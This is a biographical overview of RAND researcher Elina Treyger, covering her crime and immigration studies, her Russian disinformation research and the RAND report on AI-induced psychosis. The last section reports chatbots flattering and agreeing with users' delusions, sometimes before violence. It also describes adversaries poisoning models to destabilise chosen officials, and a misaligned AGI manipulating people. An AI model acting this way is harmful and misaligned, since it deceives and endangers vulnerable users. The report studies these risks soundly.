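# Elina Treyger: career and research on Russia, influence operations and AI

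## Education and legal career before RAND

Elina Treyger is a political scientist and lawyer at RAND, a US policy research organisation. Treyger's work there has dealt with Russia, influence operations on social media and, more recently, the security risks of AI chatbots. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort by a state or group to change what an audience believes or does. Many such operations use disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose.

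RAND does research for government agencies, foundations and private firms. Lawfare's *Andrew Radin*, a short biography of one of Treyger's co-authors, describes it as nonprofit and nonpartisan. Teams write many of its reports, and Treyger shares credit for the findings of those she co-wrote. She wrote *Countering Russian Social Media Influence* (2018) with three others, according to RAND's staff page *Elizabeth Bodine-Baron*. *Manipulating minds*, by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, introduced a RAND report on whether chatbots that feed delusions could become a national security threat.

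Before RAND, Treyger taught law and wrote about crime, migration and the police, often with statistics.

### From Harvard to George Mason

This account of Treyger's early career comes from a biographical note on the website of the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Treyger graduated from Harvard Law School in 2007 and also holds a Harvard doctorate in political science. Treyger then clerked for Judge Danny J. Boggs of the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, a federal court one level below the Supreme Court, and held an Olin/Searle fellowship at Yale Law School before becoming an assistant professor at George Mason University School of Law in Virginia.

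George Mason's working-paper series includes papers by Treyger from January 2013 to August 2015. The papers are about the side effects of state actions, namely how moving people around affects violence and how attaching another purpose to an arrest affects policing.

### Migration and homicide in Russia

Treyger argued in *Migration and Violent Crime* (2013) that social networks explain much of the disagreement in research on migration and crime. Concentrations of newcomers are associated with more violent crime in some places and less in others, and it makes no consistent difference whether the newcomers come from abroad or from elsewhere in the same country.

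Treyger argues that violence is liable to rise when migration weakens informal control, the criminologists' term for the restraint that relatives, neighbours and acquaintances exert on one another without the police. This happens when migration breaks up social ties, either among the migrants or in the places that receive them. In Treyger's account, migration does no comparable damage when people follow relatives and friends and rebuild the same circles where they settle.

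Treyger's test case was Soviet Russia, where population movements disrupted existing social structures and obstructed the formation of new ones, making it close to a pure example of migration that destroys networks. Treyger called it a "natural experiment", meaning that history happened to isolate the factor under study. Treyger compared places within Russia statistically and found that communist-era migration and settlement patterns had strongly shaped the geography of homicide after communism.

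This is an association across places. Areas that took in many newcomers under Soviet rule probably differed from others in other ways that affect homicide, and a comparison across places has to rule these out one at a time. Treyger acknowledged that Russia's migration history is idiosyncratic but argued that the lesson applies elsewhere, because the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to Russia. For lawmakers, this implies that the number of people a law causes to move may matter less than whether they can keep their networks when they do.

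### The Secure Communities study

Treyger next studied immigration enforcement in the United States with the criminologists Aaron Chalfin and Charles Loeffler. Annual deportations had grown from about 30,000 in 1990 to more than 419,000 in 2012, and the federal government increasingly relied on local police to find deportable people away from the border. Most earlier schemes had been voluntary. For instance, only about 75 of the country's 17,985 state and local law enforcement agencies had joined the partnerships that let federal authorities deputise local officers for immigration work.

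Secure Communities, which the federal government launched in 2008, gave local agencies no such choice. When police booked someone, the system automatically sent the person's fingerprints to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked them against its records. After a match, federal immigration officers determined the person's immigration status and could ask the local jail to hold them for up to 48 hours. The programme grew from 14 jurisdictions at the start to all 3,181 by January 22, 2013 (Kubrin, 2014, *Secure or Insecure Communities?*).

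Supporters expected the programme to reduce crime by removing "criminal aliens", the official term for deportable people with criminal convictions. Critics feared that officers might arrest people merely to have their immigration status checked, and that immigrants might stop talking to the police.

The slow rollout made it possible to test some of this. Counties joined at different dates, so for some months certain cities had the programme while others were still waiting for it. If the programme reduced crime, each city's crime rate should have fallen after its own start date, relative to the cities still waiting. This approach helps separate the programme's effect from national crime trends, which would have distorted a simple before-and-after comparison, and from lasting differences between counties, which would have distorted a comparison of counties with and without the programme.

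*Estimating the Effects of Immigration Enforcement On Local Policing and Crime*, an early conference version by Chalfin, Loeffler and Treyger (2013), describes the method. The researchers used monthly data from 2007 to 2011 for US cities of more than 50,000 people, and regressed the crime rate on an indicator for whether the programme was active in that city in that month. They controlled for each month, to account for anything that affected all cities at once, and for each city in each year, to account for anything peculiar to Houston in 2010, for example. The estimate therefore compares months with and without the programme within the same city and year.

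These demanding controls matter because the government sent the programme to high-priority places first instead of choosing the order of counties at random. However, the city-by-year controls would absorb most of an effect that built up gradually over several years, so the design is much better at detecting a prompt change than a slow one.

*Immigration Enforcement, Policing, and Crime* (Treyger, Chalfin and Loeffler, 2014) reported that the programme had no statistically discernible effect on any category of crime. As Kubrin quotes the results, the programme was associated with reductions of well under 1 percent in murder, rape, larceny and motor vehicle theft. The estimates for burglary and aggravated assault were somewhat larger but still not statistically significant. Crime fell no more clearly in places with a high foreign-born share of the population than elsewhere, although any gain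 in safety from removing deportable offenders should have been easiest to see there.

The programme removed people with convictions but left crime unchanged. Treyger and colleagues concluded that this was because the people it removed either would have been locked up or deported anyway or posed no identifiable risk to public safety. Older programmes already screened prisons and jails, and one of them, the Criminal Alien Program, accounted for more than 230,000 removal proceedings in 2009. The changing mix of removals fits this explanation, as the share of criminal removals involving people convicted of criminal traffic offences rose from 15.8 percent in 2009 to 23.1 percent in 2013.

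Activation also did not lead to widespread increases in arrests for any type of crime, or to more arrests of white suspects relative to Black ones. The study used the second comparison to test for bias against Hispanic people because the FBI's arrest statistics classify them as white. If police had begun to arrest more Hispanic people and correspondingly fewer other white people, the totals would have stayed the same and the study could not have detected the shift. The researchers acknowledged this limit, and their working paper, *Estimating the Effects of Immigration Enforcement on Local Policing and Crime* (Treyger, Chalfin and Loeffler, 2014), also confined the conclusion to the country's biggest cities.

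In a response in the same issue of *Criminology & Public Policy*, Kubrin, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, urged the government to abandon the programme. Kubrin accepted the crime results but did not think they were enough to justify ending it, since a policy that fails to reduce crime might still do no harm. Kubrin therefore added seven further reasons, including the harm to the children of deported parents and the reluctance of many police chiefs. The reason most relevant to the study is that the programme may lead immigrants who fear the police not to report crimes against them.

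This matters because police figures count only the crimes that come to police attention. Suppose that crimes against a group rise by 16 percent while the share that victims report falls by 14 percent. The recorded total hardly moves. The first of those numbers is a real estimate: a research brief from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, used the same staggered rollout to study victimisation and crime reporting, and concluded that Secure Communities raised the victimisation rate of Hispanic people by 16 percent. That would mean 1.3 million additional crimes over two years, most of them property crimes, with no change in overall victimisation among non-Hispanic people. (The 14 percent is only the fall in reporting that would be needed to hide such a rise.)

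So both studies can be right. The 2014 result is still strong evidence against the claim that Secure Communities brought a quick and sizeable fall in serious crime, unless people also began reporting more of it, which nobody seems to have expected. It is much weaker evidence against the critics' fears, because falling trust in the police would itself distort the figures.

*Reconsideration of Secure Communities Rollout Reveals Preemptive Local-Federal Cooperation in Immigration Enforcement* (2026) raises a separate doubt, arguing that a policy's formal start may be a poor guide to when it begins to disrupt immigrant communities. If local police were cooperating with federal agents before activation, some of the months counted as "before" already include part of the effect, which would tend to shrink the measured difference towards zero. This problem applies to any study that relies on the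 official dates, including the one by Treyger, Chalfin and Loeffler.

### Incentives to arrest

In *Collateral Incentives to Arrest*, Treyger (2015) returned to Secure Communities, this time alone and mainly as a lawyer. She asked what happens when an arrest triggers a useful process unrelated to the crime in question.

Treyger calls an incentive to arrest "collateral" when it meets two conditions. It leads police to base arrests on factors irrelevant to whether the suspect committed the crime of arrest, and police get the full benefit whether or not the suspect is guilty or ever prosecuted. Fingerprint screening under Secure Communities creates such an incentive. An officer who wants more immigration enforcement, and who could either arrest someone for a minor offence or let them go, has a reason to arrest people who seem likely to be in the country unlawfully. The screening happens at booking,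 so it occurs even if prosecutors drop the charge the next day. Laws that let police take DNA from people on arrest create a similar incentive to arrest likely repeat offenders.

Treyger granted that immigration screening and DNA collection serve important public goals, but raised one objection about the purpose of arrests and another about practical effects. In the 1960s, scholars of criminal procedure such as Wayne LaFave documented police using arrests for many purposes, including to make prostitutes undergo medical examinations. These scholars held that an arrest for any purpose other than prosecution is illegitimate, a principle that Treyger argued has largely survived into the modern era. The practical objection was that collateral incentives are likely to worsen unjustified inequalities in who gets arrested and lower the quality of arrests for some crimes. Treyger expected these effects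 to reach beyond the petty offences where police discretion usually causes concern.

The 2015 article is in some tension with the earlier study, which looked for changes in arrests and found none. The conflict is milder than it appears, because the arrest data could not show the most likely change, a shift towards Hispanic suspects within the "white" category. Still, the 2015 article predicted how police would behave and did not measure it. Its argument about inequality depends on those predictions coming true, though its argument from principle does not.

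Beyond the two examples, Treyger warned that the temptation to use the moment of arrest for some further policy grows with the number and reach of electronic databases, and advised resisting it.

### Commentary on the Supreme Court

Between 2012 and 2016, Treyger also recorded five episodes of SCOTUScast, a Federalist Society audio series on US Supreme Court cases. The episodes covered four cases, three of which concerned the Fourth Amendment's limits on police searches.

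| Case | Recordings | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Florida v. Jardines | November 2012, April 2013 | Do police carry out a search, in the constitutional sense, when they bring a drug-sniffing dog to the front door of a house? |
| Florida v. Harris | November 2012, April 2013 (same episodes) | How much proof of a dog's reliability must the state offer before the dog's alert justifies searching a vehicle? |
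| Fernandez v. California | November 2013, March 2014 | May police search a home with one resident's consent after arresting and removing another resident who had refused? |
| Lynch v. Morales-Santana | November 2016 | May the law make it harder for unmarried American fathers than for unmarried American mothers to pass citizenship to a child born abroad? |

The Federalist Society states on its list of contributors that a listing shows only that a person has taken part and implies no other endorsement. It also states that it takes no position on particular legal or public policy issues and that any opinions are the speaker's own.

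## Research at RAND on Russia and its use of social media

In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published their finding that Russian president Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to disrupt the 2016 American presidential election. Part of the campaign ran on social media, where bots (automated accounts) and trolls (people paid to post under false identities) spread disinformation.

### The disinformation chain

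Treyger co-wrote *Countering Russian Social Media Influence* (2018) with Bodine-Baron, Helmus and Andrew Radin. It examines possible responses to Russian influence campaigns on social media. The team surveyed proposals from academic articles, think tanks, the press and law journals, then held a workshop to discuss each part of the problem, according to a notice of the same title from IPA, an association of information professionals.

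The authors modeled a campaign as a "disinformation chain" with four links. Russian leaders start it, Russian agencies and their proxies carry it out, social media platforms and other channels amplify it, and American readers and viewers consume it. The model is deliberately simplified, and it helps show where someone could interrupt a campaign and who could do so. For example, a government can put pressure on Moscow but cannot rewrite Facebook's software.

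Several of the recommendations address a particular link in the chain. Bodine-Baron and colleagues proposed clear and enforceable norms for state behaviour on social media, aimed at Russia's leaders. They wanted the government to counter the agencies and proxies by funding better academic tools for identifying disinformation and tracing who is behind it. They asked platforms to be more open about the policies and algorithms they use to detect and remove it. None of the main recommendations directly addressed the audience, but Treyger's later work proposed that the US military train troops and their families to recognise disinformation.

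The experts the team consulted agreed that existing efforts were fragmented. Companies, agencies and researchers were each proposing solutions, and sometimes carrying them out, with little idea of what the others were doing. The team therefore also recommended a formal system for the government and social media companies to share information.

They advised Washington to put defence before punishment when trying to influence Moscow's decisions. *Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media* (Treyger, Cheravitch and Cohen, 2022) favours a similar approach, because there was little evidence that deterring individual Russian operators would work and Russia had escalated when the West imposed penalties such as sanctions. Punishment also requires proof of who wrote a false story, whereas readers who have learned to doubt such stories can do so whoever wrote them.

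### Syria and Europe

Treyger has also studied Russia's use of military force. *Understanding Russia's Intervention in Syria*, which she wrote with Charap and Geist, examines why Moscow entered the Syrian civil war in 2015 and whether it might intervene elsewhere outside the former Soviet Union. It compares the 2015 intervention with four smaller ones, in Libya, Afghanistan, Yemen and Syria before 2015.

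Charap and colleagues concluded that Russia's 2015 decision to intervene in Syria came from an extraordinary combination of political motives and military conditions that was very unlikely to recur. The threshold was lower for smaller interventions, which went beyond diplomacy but stopped short of openly using the armed forces. A conflict could prompt one if it seriously threatened Russian security, as in Afghanistan, offered a large geopolitical gain, as in Libya, or combined a moderate threat with a moderate gain, as in Syria before 2015. The researchers therefore expected more small interventions. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine does not test that forecast, because the study covered only conflicts beyond Russia's immediate neighbourhood.

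In another RAND study, Treyger and five co-authors applied research on persuasion and manipulation to Russian information efforts in Europe. They also described possible defences for the US European Command and its partners.

### The 2022 report and its sources

Treyger is the first author of *Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media*, which the Air Force Special Operations Command commissioned. The command had reason to worry about its own people because hackers posing as Islamic State supporters, under the name Cyber Caliphate, had sent death threats to wives of American servicemen. Western intelligence services came to regard the group as a Russian front.

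The report covers Russia's methods and spending before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The research was finished in September 2019 and was not revised after the invasion.

To learn how Russian officers think about social media, Treyger and colleagues read official doctrine and Russian-language military journals. The officers seldom write openly about their own country's methods, so the team had to infer Russia's approach from abstract discussions and from descriptions of what the officers believe the United States is doing. To study the campaigns themselves, the team used official investigations, indictments, research by independent groups, press reports and anonymous interviews. Some members also did fieldwork in Kyiv in early 2019. The team could study only operations that had been discovered and disclosed, so their sample may over-represent careless ones.

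### Social media as threat and weapon

Russian strategists use the term "information confrontation" for roughly what Western writers call information warfare. It goes on in both peace and war, and has a technical side, aimed at the systems that carry information, and a psychological side, aimed at soldiers and the public. It therefore includes both hacking a politician's emails and posting false stories about that politician.

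Russian officers were slow to grasp what the internet might do. A 1999 textbook on psychological warfare from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, mentioned the internet only twice. It also warned of a mythical computer virus that used colours and flicker to hypnotise users or bring them close to death.

Russian leaders feared social media before they took much interest in using it. They believed that the United States had engineered the "colour revolutions", the uprisings that removed governments in former Soviet states in the early 2000s. They also blamed it for the Arab Spring and for the Moscow protests that followed the disputed parliamentary election of 2011. In a 2013 speech General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's general staff, cited the Arab Spring as proof that foreign intervention could quickly push a thriving state into chaos. Mark Galeotti, the Russia specialist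 who coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine", later explained that Gerasimov had been describing a threat from the West, though many Western commentators had taken the speech for a Russian plan of attack and used the phrase to describe it.

Russia became more interested in using social media as a weapon after its 2008 war with Georgia, when Russian observers concluded that Georgia had won the contest for world opinion. Military writers came to value social media because it was cheap, reached far, worked instantly and left little trace of a government's involvement. These qualities appealed to Russia because it could not match American conventional forces. According to Treyger and colleagues, Russia's use of social media beyond the former Soviet Union rose most sharply in 2014, partly because of how the West reacted to the conflict in Ukraine.

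Russian officers thus present their campaigns as a reply to Western ones. It is unclear from the sources how far they believe this, since attributing a method to the enemy is also the accepted way to discuss it in print. The belief mattered to the Air Force either way, because Russian analysts had long overrated American psychological operations, especially Commando Solo, an aircraft that broadcasts radio and television to foreign audiences. Treyger and her co-authors warned that sending it near Russia's borders could unintentionally escalate a crisis.

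### Who runs the campaigns

Treyger and colleagues divide the operators by their relationship to the Russian state. The GRU is probably the most important of the government bodies. State-affiliated organisations include the broadcasters RT and Sputnik, which usually work openly, and the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company of paid trolls in St Petersburg. The rest are a changing mix of freelance hackers, bloggers, activists and businessmen who help when it suits them.

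No single headquarters appears to direct all this. The Kremlin gives state media editors spoken guidance on themes, but it is unclear how closely anyone supervises a particular social media operation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin, reportedly started the IRA without Kremlin instructions. US intelligence agencies were highly confident that Putin personally ordered the interference in the 2016 election, but his link to the IRA's part in it remained unclear.

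A 2016 case in Germany shows how an unplanned campaign can look planned. Social media accounts spread a fabricated story that Arab or Muslim immigrants had raped a Russian-German girl named Lisa. Russian media repeated it, and then Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov did too. Galeotti interprets this as Russian officials exploiting a story that had started independently.

The loose arrangement helps Moscow because Putin can attribute an operation to patriotic volunteers, but it also wastes effort. In 2016 the GRU, the IRA and a hacking group that experts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service all targeted the American election, and they sometimes duplicated one another's work.

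These findings complicate the 2018 model, in which campaigns start with Russia's leaders. If many campaigns start lower down, pressure on the Kremlin would not stop all of them, although it might discourage people who act hoping to please it.

### Scale and cost

Treyger and colleagues found the Russian effort neither well organised nor especially well resourced, contrary to its popular image. Estimates of the IRA's staff range from about 250 to more than 1,000, perhaps because it grew quickly, and its English-language team numbered around 80. RT, Sputnik and the IRA together probably cost less than $500 million a year. The US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and other foreign-facing broadcasters, spent about $794 million in 2017, though the researchers caution that the two sets of activities are not directly comparable.

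Individual operations could cost very little:

| Activity | Reported cost | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| IRA project aimed at US politics | About $12 million a year in 2016 and 2017 | More than $10 million in the first half of 2018 |
| IRA advertising on Facebook around the US election | About $74,000 | The largest shares went on ads about conservative and African American politics |
| GRU campaign promoting Russia's account of the Second World War | $280 in advertising | About 213,000 viewers |
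| Test by researchers who hired Russian operators in 2018 | $250 | 730 tweets from 25 accounts in two weeks, plus 100 posts on forums and blogs |

The IRA could reach many people for little money. One of its accounts, "PoliteMelanie", gained 25,000 Twitter followers in six months, and users retweeted it more than 125,000 times. Many of its posts were apolitical, probably to win followers' trust. The IRA also wrote more than 3,000 Facebook and Instagram posts on Syria, presenting Russia's intervention there as necessary to defeat Islamic State.

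### What Ukraine tried

Ukraine was the hardest case, because Russia knew the country well and combined disinformation with armed force. During the fighting of 2014 and 2015 in the eastern Donbas region, Ukrainian soldiers received text messages telling them they were surrounded and abandoned. Liam Collins, an American colonel, described how such messages could help Russian forces target artillery. Minutes after the first text, a soldier's family would receive another, falsely reporting the soldier's death. When worried relatives called or texted the front, Russian forces detected the cluster of active phones and shelled the location.

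Ukraine's army banned phones at the front, but soldiers smuggled them in. In May 2017 the government also blocked VKontakte (VK), a popular Russian social network it suspected of close ties to Russia's security services. Ukrainian posts on VK fell by about half as the ban took effect, which reduced Russia's access to Ukrainians' personal data. But the users who stayed were younger and more ideological, and pro-Russian propaganda among them increased. Russian operators also moved to Facebook and YouTube, and Russia turned back towards traditional media.

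Early in the war, Ukrainian agencies gave conflicting accounts of battles and casualties, which made it easier to believe Russian claims that Ukraine's army was collapsing. Under a "One Voice" policy, agency heads began to meet daily, agree on a single account and present it at a press conference. Volunteers also founded fact-checking groups such as StopFake, which was publishing in 11 languages by 2019.

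Supporters of One Voice credit it with raising trust in the army, but Treyger and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of other events. StopFake's growth shows demand for its work, but not whether the work changed anyone's beliefs. The researchers still recommended that the US military issue prompt, consistent public statements, and warned that broad bans bring mixed results. Consistent statements require few resources and remove the confusion that Russian operators had exploited.

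### Do the campaigns change minds?

Treyger and her co-authors found that the few rigorous studies, including one of American Twitter users by Christopher Bail and colleagues, gave no clear answer on whether Russian disinformation changes politically important opinions or behaviour in Western countries. Researchers also disagree about its reach. Two groups examined Russian activity on Twitter around the Brexit referendum. One found that RT and Sputnik had outperformed other pro-Leave voices, while the other found that Russian accounts contributed relatively little.

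Treyger and nine co-authors wrote *Combating Foreign Disinformation on Social Media* (Cohen, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2021), the overview volume of the same series. Drawing on more than 150 interviews, they similarly concluded that such campaigns can intimidate, divide and discredit, but found limited evidence that the campaigns change strongly held beliefs.

The clearest evidence of persuasion that Treyger and colleagues cite is a study which found that Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian parties in Ukraine's 2014 elections. That result may not apply to anonymous Twitter accounts in the United States, because Ukraine had close linguistic and cultural ties to Russia and a large audience already used to Russian media.

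The case for defence does not depend on mass persuasion, though. The messages to soldiers in the Donbas could cause deaths by prompting a few phone calls. A false report from a hijacked military account could cause panic even if people stopped believing it within the hour. These risks depend on timing and targeting, so they are hard to judge from average effects on public opinion.

Treyger and her coauthors also argue that the campaigns' notoriety is itself a kind of success for Russia, because it makes people doubt elections and the news. This argument is weaker because it implies that almost any campaign that attracts attention succeeds, even one that persuades nobody. Much of the attention also comes from people warning about the danger.

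Moscow may continue its social media campaigns whatever their true effect. Treyger and colleagues found that Russians generally describe these efforts as successful, and noted that some have a financial reason to do so, since reports of success help to secure the next budget. In early 2014, for example, a GRU campaign in Ukraine drew 200,000 Facebook views in a day, and its officers told their superiors that most users agreed with the posts.

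### The risk of blaming Russia too often

If alarm about Russian influence helps Russia, false alarms help it too, without any effort on its part. Treyger and her co-authors advised the US military to take care not to attribute too much online disinformation to Moscow. Many people in Western countries hold views that match the Kremlin's for reasons of their own, and software that flags bots or pro-Russian content will catch some of them along with Russian operators. The researchers therefore wanted human analysts to check the context before anyone assigned blame.

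They counted freelancers as part of the Russian effort if they spread material to advance Moscow's interests or win its favour, and excluded people who did so entirely for their own reasons. This distinction is difficult to apply because two accounts could post the same sentence for different reasons. During the Syrian war, the hashtag #SyriaHoax carried the false claim that videos of a 2017 chemical attack were fake. Analysts believed that it began in a state-backed campaign, but many who repeated it probably had their own motives. Calling all of them Russian agents would exaggerate Moscow's reach and misrepresent a domestic disagreement as a foreign attack.

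### Forecasts and the arrival of generative AI

The authors expected Russia to keep the same goals and improve its methods. They predicted more sophisticated hacking and greater use of "big data and AI tools" to tailor messages to narrow groups of people. They also worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications of audio or video. A deepfake that shows a candidate in a scandal on the eve of an election may affect votes before anyone can expose it.

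Other predictions required no advanced technology. After Facebook removed the IRA's "Black Matters" page, the operators opened another called "BM", used more positive themes and steered visitors to a website outside Facebook's control. The authors also expected more use of real local people, whose long online histories make them hard to tell from ordinary users. Before Ukraine's 2019 election, according to the country's security service, a Russian agent confessed to an effort to pay Ukrainians for access to their Facebook pages.

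Later campaigns have also relied on simple deception. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes a Kremlin-backed campaign called Doppelganger that clones the sites of real news outlets and fills them with pro-Kremlin articles. NewsGuard also tracks CopyCop, a network whose sites often imitate news organisations or use their logos. Russian operators had already imitated pro-Ukrainian websites during the fighting of 2014 and 2015.

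The forecasts that Treyger and colleagues made in 2019 covered the use of AI to choose targets and fake sound or pictures, but not to write text. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, can do much of the writing for which the IRA employed its trolls. It could make a campaign cheaper and remove the language mistakes that had sometimes exposed Russian authors, as when texts sent to Ukrainian soldiers failed to reproduce the local mixture of Russian and Ukrainian.

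Making text easier to produce would not necessarily bring more influence. "Secondary Infektion", an operation that researchers attributed to Russian intelligence, published in nine languages on 30 platforms, yet almost none of its stories attracted much attention. It generally used each account only once, so the accounts never built a following, and more text would not have solved that problem. An LLM would help more with running an account like PoliteMelanie, which had to hold readers' interest for months before it could be of use.

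## The RAND report on AI-induced psychosis as a security threat

An LLM can also affect what a person believes without a troll or government directing it. During 2025, journalists reported on people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, had come to believe that it was sentient or was revealing conspiracies to them. Most discussion treated this as a health problem. In *Manipulating Minds: Security Implications of AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), Treyger and colleagues asked whether it could also threaten national security, and in particular whether an adversary could deliberately cause such episodes.

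### What the term covers

Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality. Its signs include hallucinations, disordered thinking and delusions, which are beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. AI-induced psychosis (AIP) is RAND's term for delusions or psychotic episodes that chatbot use appears to cause or worsen. It is not a clinical diagnosis. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* uses a similar definition, covering delusions that develop or deepen in association with heavy chatbot use.

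Treyger and her co-authors found that whether a count includes the worsening of an existing illness largely determines how common AI-induced psychosis looks and how much of a security risk it seems to pose. A strict count would include only people who had no earlier symptoms and then had a full psychotic episode. A looser one would add people with schizophrenia whose chatbot agreed with a delusion they already held, and perhaps people with one strange belief and no other symptom.

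Popular usage is even looser. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) complained that people apply the label whenever AI is involved, which obscures the cases where a chatbot may have induced the illness. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a physician's commentary on the RAND report, mentions a gunman who used ChatGPT to plan a shooting at Florida State University. That use was dangerous, but it does not show that the chatbot made him delusional.

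### The feedback loop

According to Treyger and colleagues, the leading explanation is a feedback loop between the chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and the user's vulnerabilities. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that the neighbours seem to be watching the house, and the chatbot agrees that this sounds worrying. The user takes the agreement as confirmation from a knowledgeable source and returns with a stronger version of the suspicion. The chatbot's next reply then builds on a conversation that already treats the suspicion as true. Over many sessions the belief grows stronger, and the user may spend less time with people who would dispute it.

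Some features of commercial chatbots could strengthen the loop. Developers often optimise these chatbots for engagement and user satisfaction, which "unintentionally rewards…conspiratorial exchanges", according to the RAND report, as quoted in Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can also return to a shared fantasy weeks later.

HSToday describes a case that closely fits this pattern. A 56-year-old man in Connecticut with a history of alcoholism and suicidality came to call ChatGPT his best friend. It agreed that his mother was trying to poison him through his car's air conditioning and told him his vigilance was "fully justified". In August 2025 he killed her and then himself.

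The loop is plausible but unproven. 404 Media reports that studies and OpenAI have found that users of some LLMs are more likely to show signs of a mental health crisis the longer a session lasts. The loop would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if people in crisis stayed online longer. Other papers propose much the same mechanism, including *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026). Both call their accounts provisional. Their agreement adds little confirmation, partly because Tong and colleagues relied largely on media accounts and court documents, which are often incomplete.

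### The 49 documented cases

Kiplinger reports that the RAND team found 49 documented cases of people losing contact with reality after extended chatbot use, and that about half of them had earlier mental health conditions. According to the team's own summary, most had prior conditions or delusions, a broader category that may explain the higher share. A minority might have had no earlier mental health concerns.

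Some cases ended in violence or death. More often people stopped taking prescribed medicine or withdrew from others.

The collection is larger than an earlier one by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues. They examined 17 cases that news articles described in detail between April and June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Neither collection can show how common AIP is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many people used chatbots heavily without harm. Treyger and her co-authors called the evidence "sparse and uneven".

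The share of people with no earlier illness is especially uncertain, because a reporter may find no earlier diagnosis for someone who was already ill. The Harvard Gazette's expert cautioned that press reports may also omit details such as a family history of schizophrenia.

### How many people might it affect?

Since the known cases cannot supply a rate, one way to think about scale is to multiply five quantities:

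users × share predisposed to psychosis × sessions per person a year × chance that a session reinforces a delusion × chance that this triggers an episode

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots, 1 percent of them are predisposed, and each has 100 sessions a year. Predisposed people then have 100 million sessions a year. If one in 10,000 of those sessions reinforces a delusion, there are 10,000 such sessions a year. If one in 100 of these triggers an episode, there are 100 cases a year.

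Surveys and company records could narrow down the first three quantities. The two probabilities are much harder to measure, and modest changes in them move the answer from dozens to thousands:

| Chance that a session reinforces a delusion | Chance that this triggers an episode | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
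| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 |

In a later experiment relevant to the first of these probabilities, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones for comparison, according to The Washington Times (2026). JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to the psychotic statements, although GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use. The researchers judged the rates of such answers unacceptable for a clinical or public health setting, Psychiatric News reports.

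So once a user voices a delusion, a poor answer is far more likely than one in 10,000. The chance across all sessions could still be that low, since even predisposed people spend much of their time asking about things like recipes or homework, and a single poor answer may not strengthen a belief. The experiment did not measure how the replies affected anyone's beliefs.

The multiplication also applies one average probability to every session, which would hide differences in risk between users. If the feedback loop is real, the hundredth conversation about the same delusion is more dangerous than the first, and most of the harm would fall on a small number of very heavy users.

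In October 2025, OpenAI published a figure that looks much larger, but it covers everyone who shows possible signs of a mental health emergency while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, and not only people with AIP. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of active users show such signs, which include signs of psychosis or mania, in a given week. For 100 million users, that would be 70,000 people.

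### Accidental harm and deliberate use

Treyger and colleagues argue that whether AIP is a security threat depends on how many people it affects, who they are and what it leads them to do, so even a large number of cases would not automatically amount to one. They examined three kinds of scenario: "epistemic drift", in which chatbots reinforce delusions although nobody intends it; weaponisation, in which an adversary tries to produce the effect; and scenarios involving a severely misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI).

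Treyger and her coauthors saw little near-term danger, mainly because they expected the most plausible cases of epistemic drift to be limited in scale and not concentrated among people who could affect national security. Several hundred episodes a year would be disastrous for the people involved, but few of them would have access to military secrets.

Mass harm is possible in principle. In the report's most extreme example, according to HSToday, one group becomes deluded into destroying another, as in the Rwandan genocide. HSToday describes this as unlikely and says a rise in suicides, homicides and other violent crime is more plausible. Even a slight rise would seriously harm public health and the economy if it continued for years across a country as large as the United States.

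An adversary might try to cause such harm by tampering with a model or its training data. Treyger and her co-authors had little doubt that America's adversaries were interested in these psychological effects, but they identified technical, biological, commercial and strategic limits on what anyone could achieve. According to Kiplinger's summary, success would be difficult partly because leading AI companies would probably spot a large campaign quickly, many people are not susceptible, and beliefs are hard to turn into actions. Most of what a deluded person might do would also be of no use to a foreign government.

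The report presents attacks on chosen individuals or small groups, whose impaired judgment or harmful acts could disrupt national security work, as the most worrying possibility. The target might be a senior official or someone close to one. In one hypothetical example, the target comes to believe that a chatbot is sentient and must be listened to. A single intelligence officer in that state could do great damage, and a company would have more trouble noticing a handful of conversations than a campaign against millions. But such attacks are not necessarily likely, because the attacker would have to find someone who was both important and susceptible, and whose colleagues would not notice the change.

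One of HSToday's examples does not fit neatly into either category. On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. No foreign government had selected him, and he held no sensitive post. An accidental case can still become a security matter if the person fixes on a prominent target, so the risk does not depend only on the jobs of the people affected.

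Chatbot use inside government is also growing. Kiplinger notes that the Pentagon has introduced chatbots for military personnel and that some government employees use unapproved ones for work. This makes it harder to be reassured by who uses chatbots, though it does not make those employees more susceptible.

### What AGI might change

AGI is a hypothetical AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. If an AGI were severely misaligned, it might manipulate people for its own ends, without a human adversary to choose the targets.

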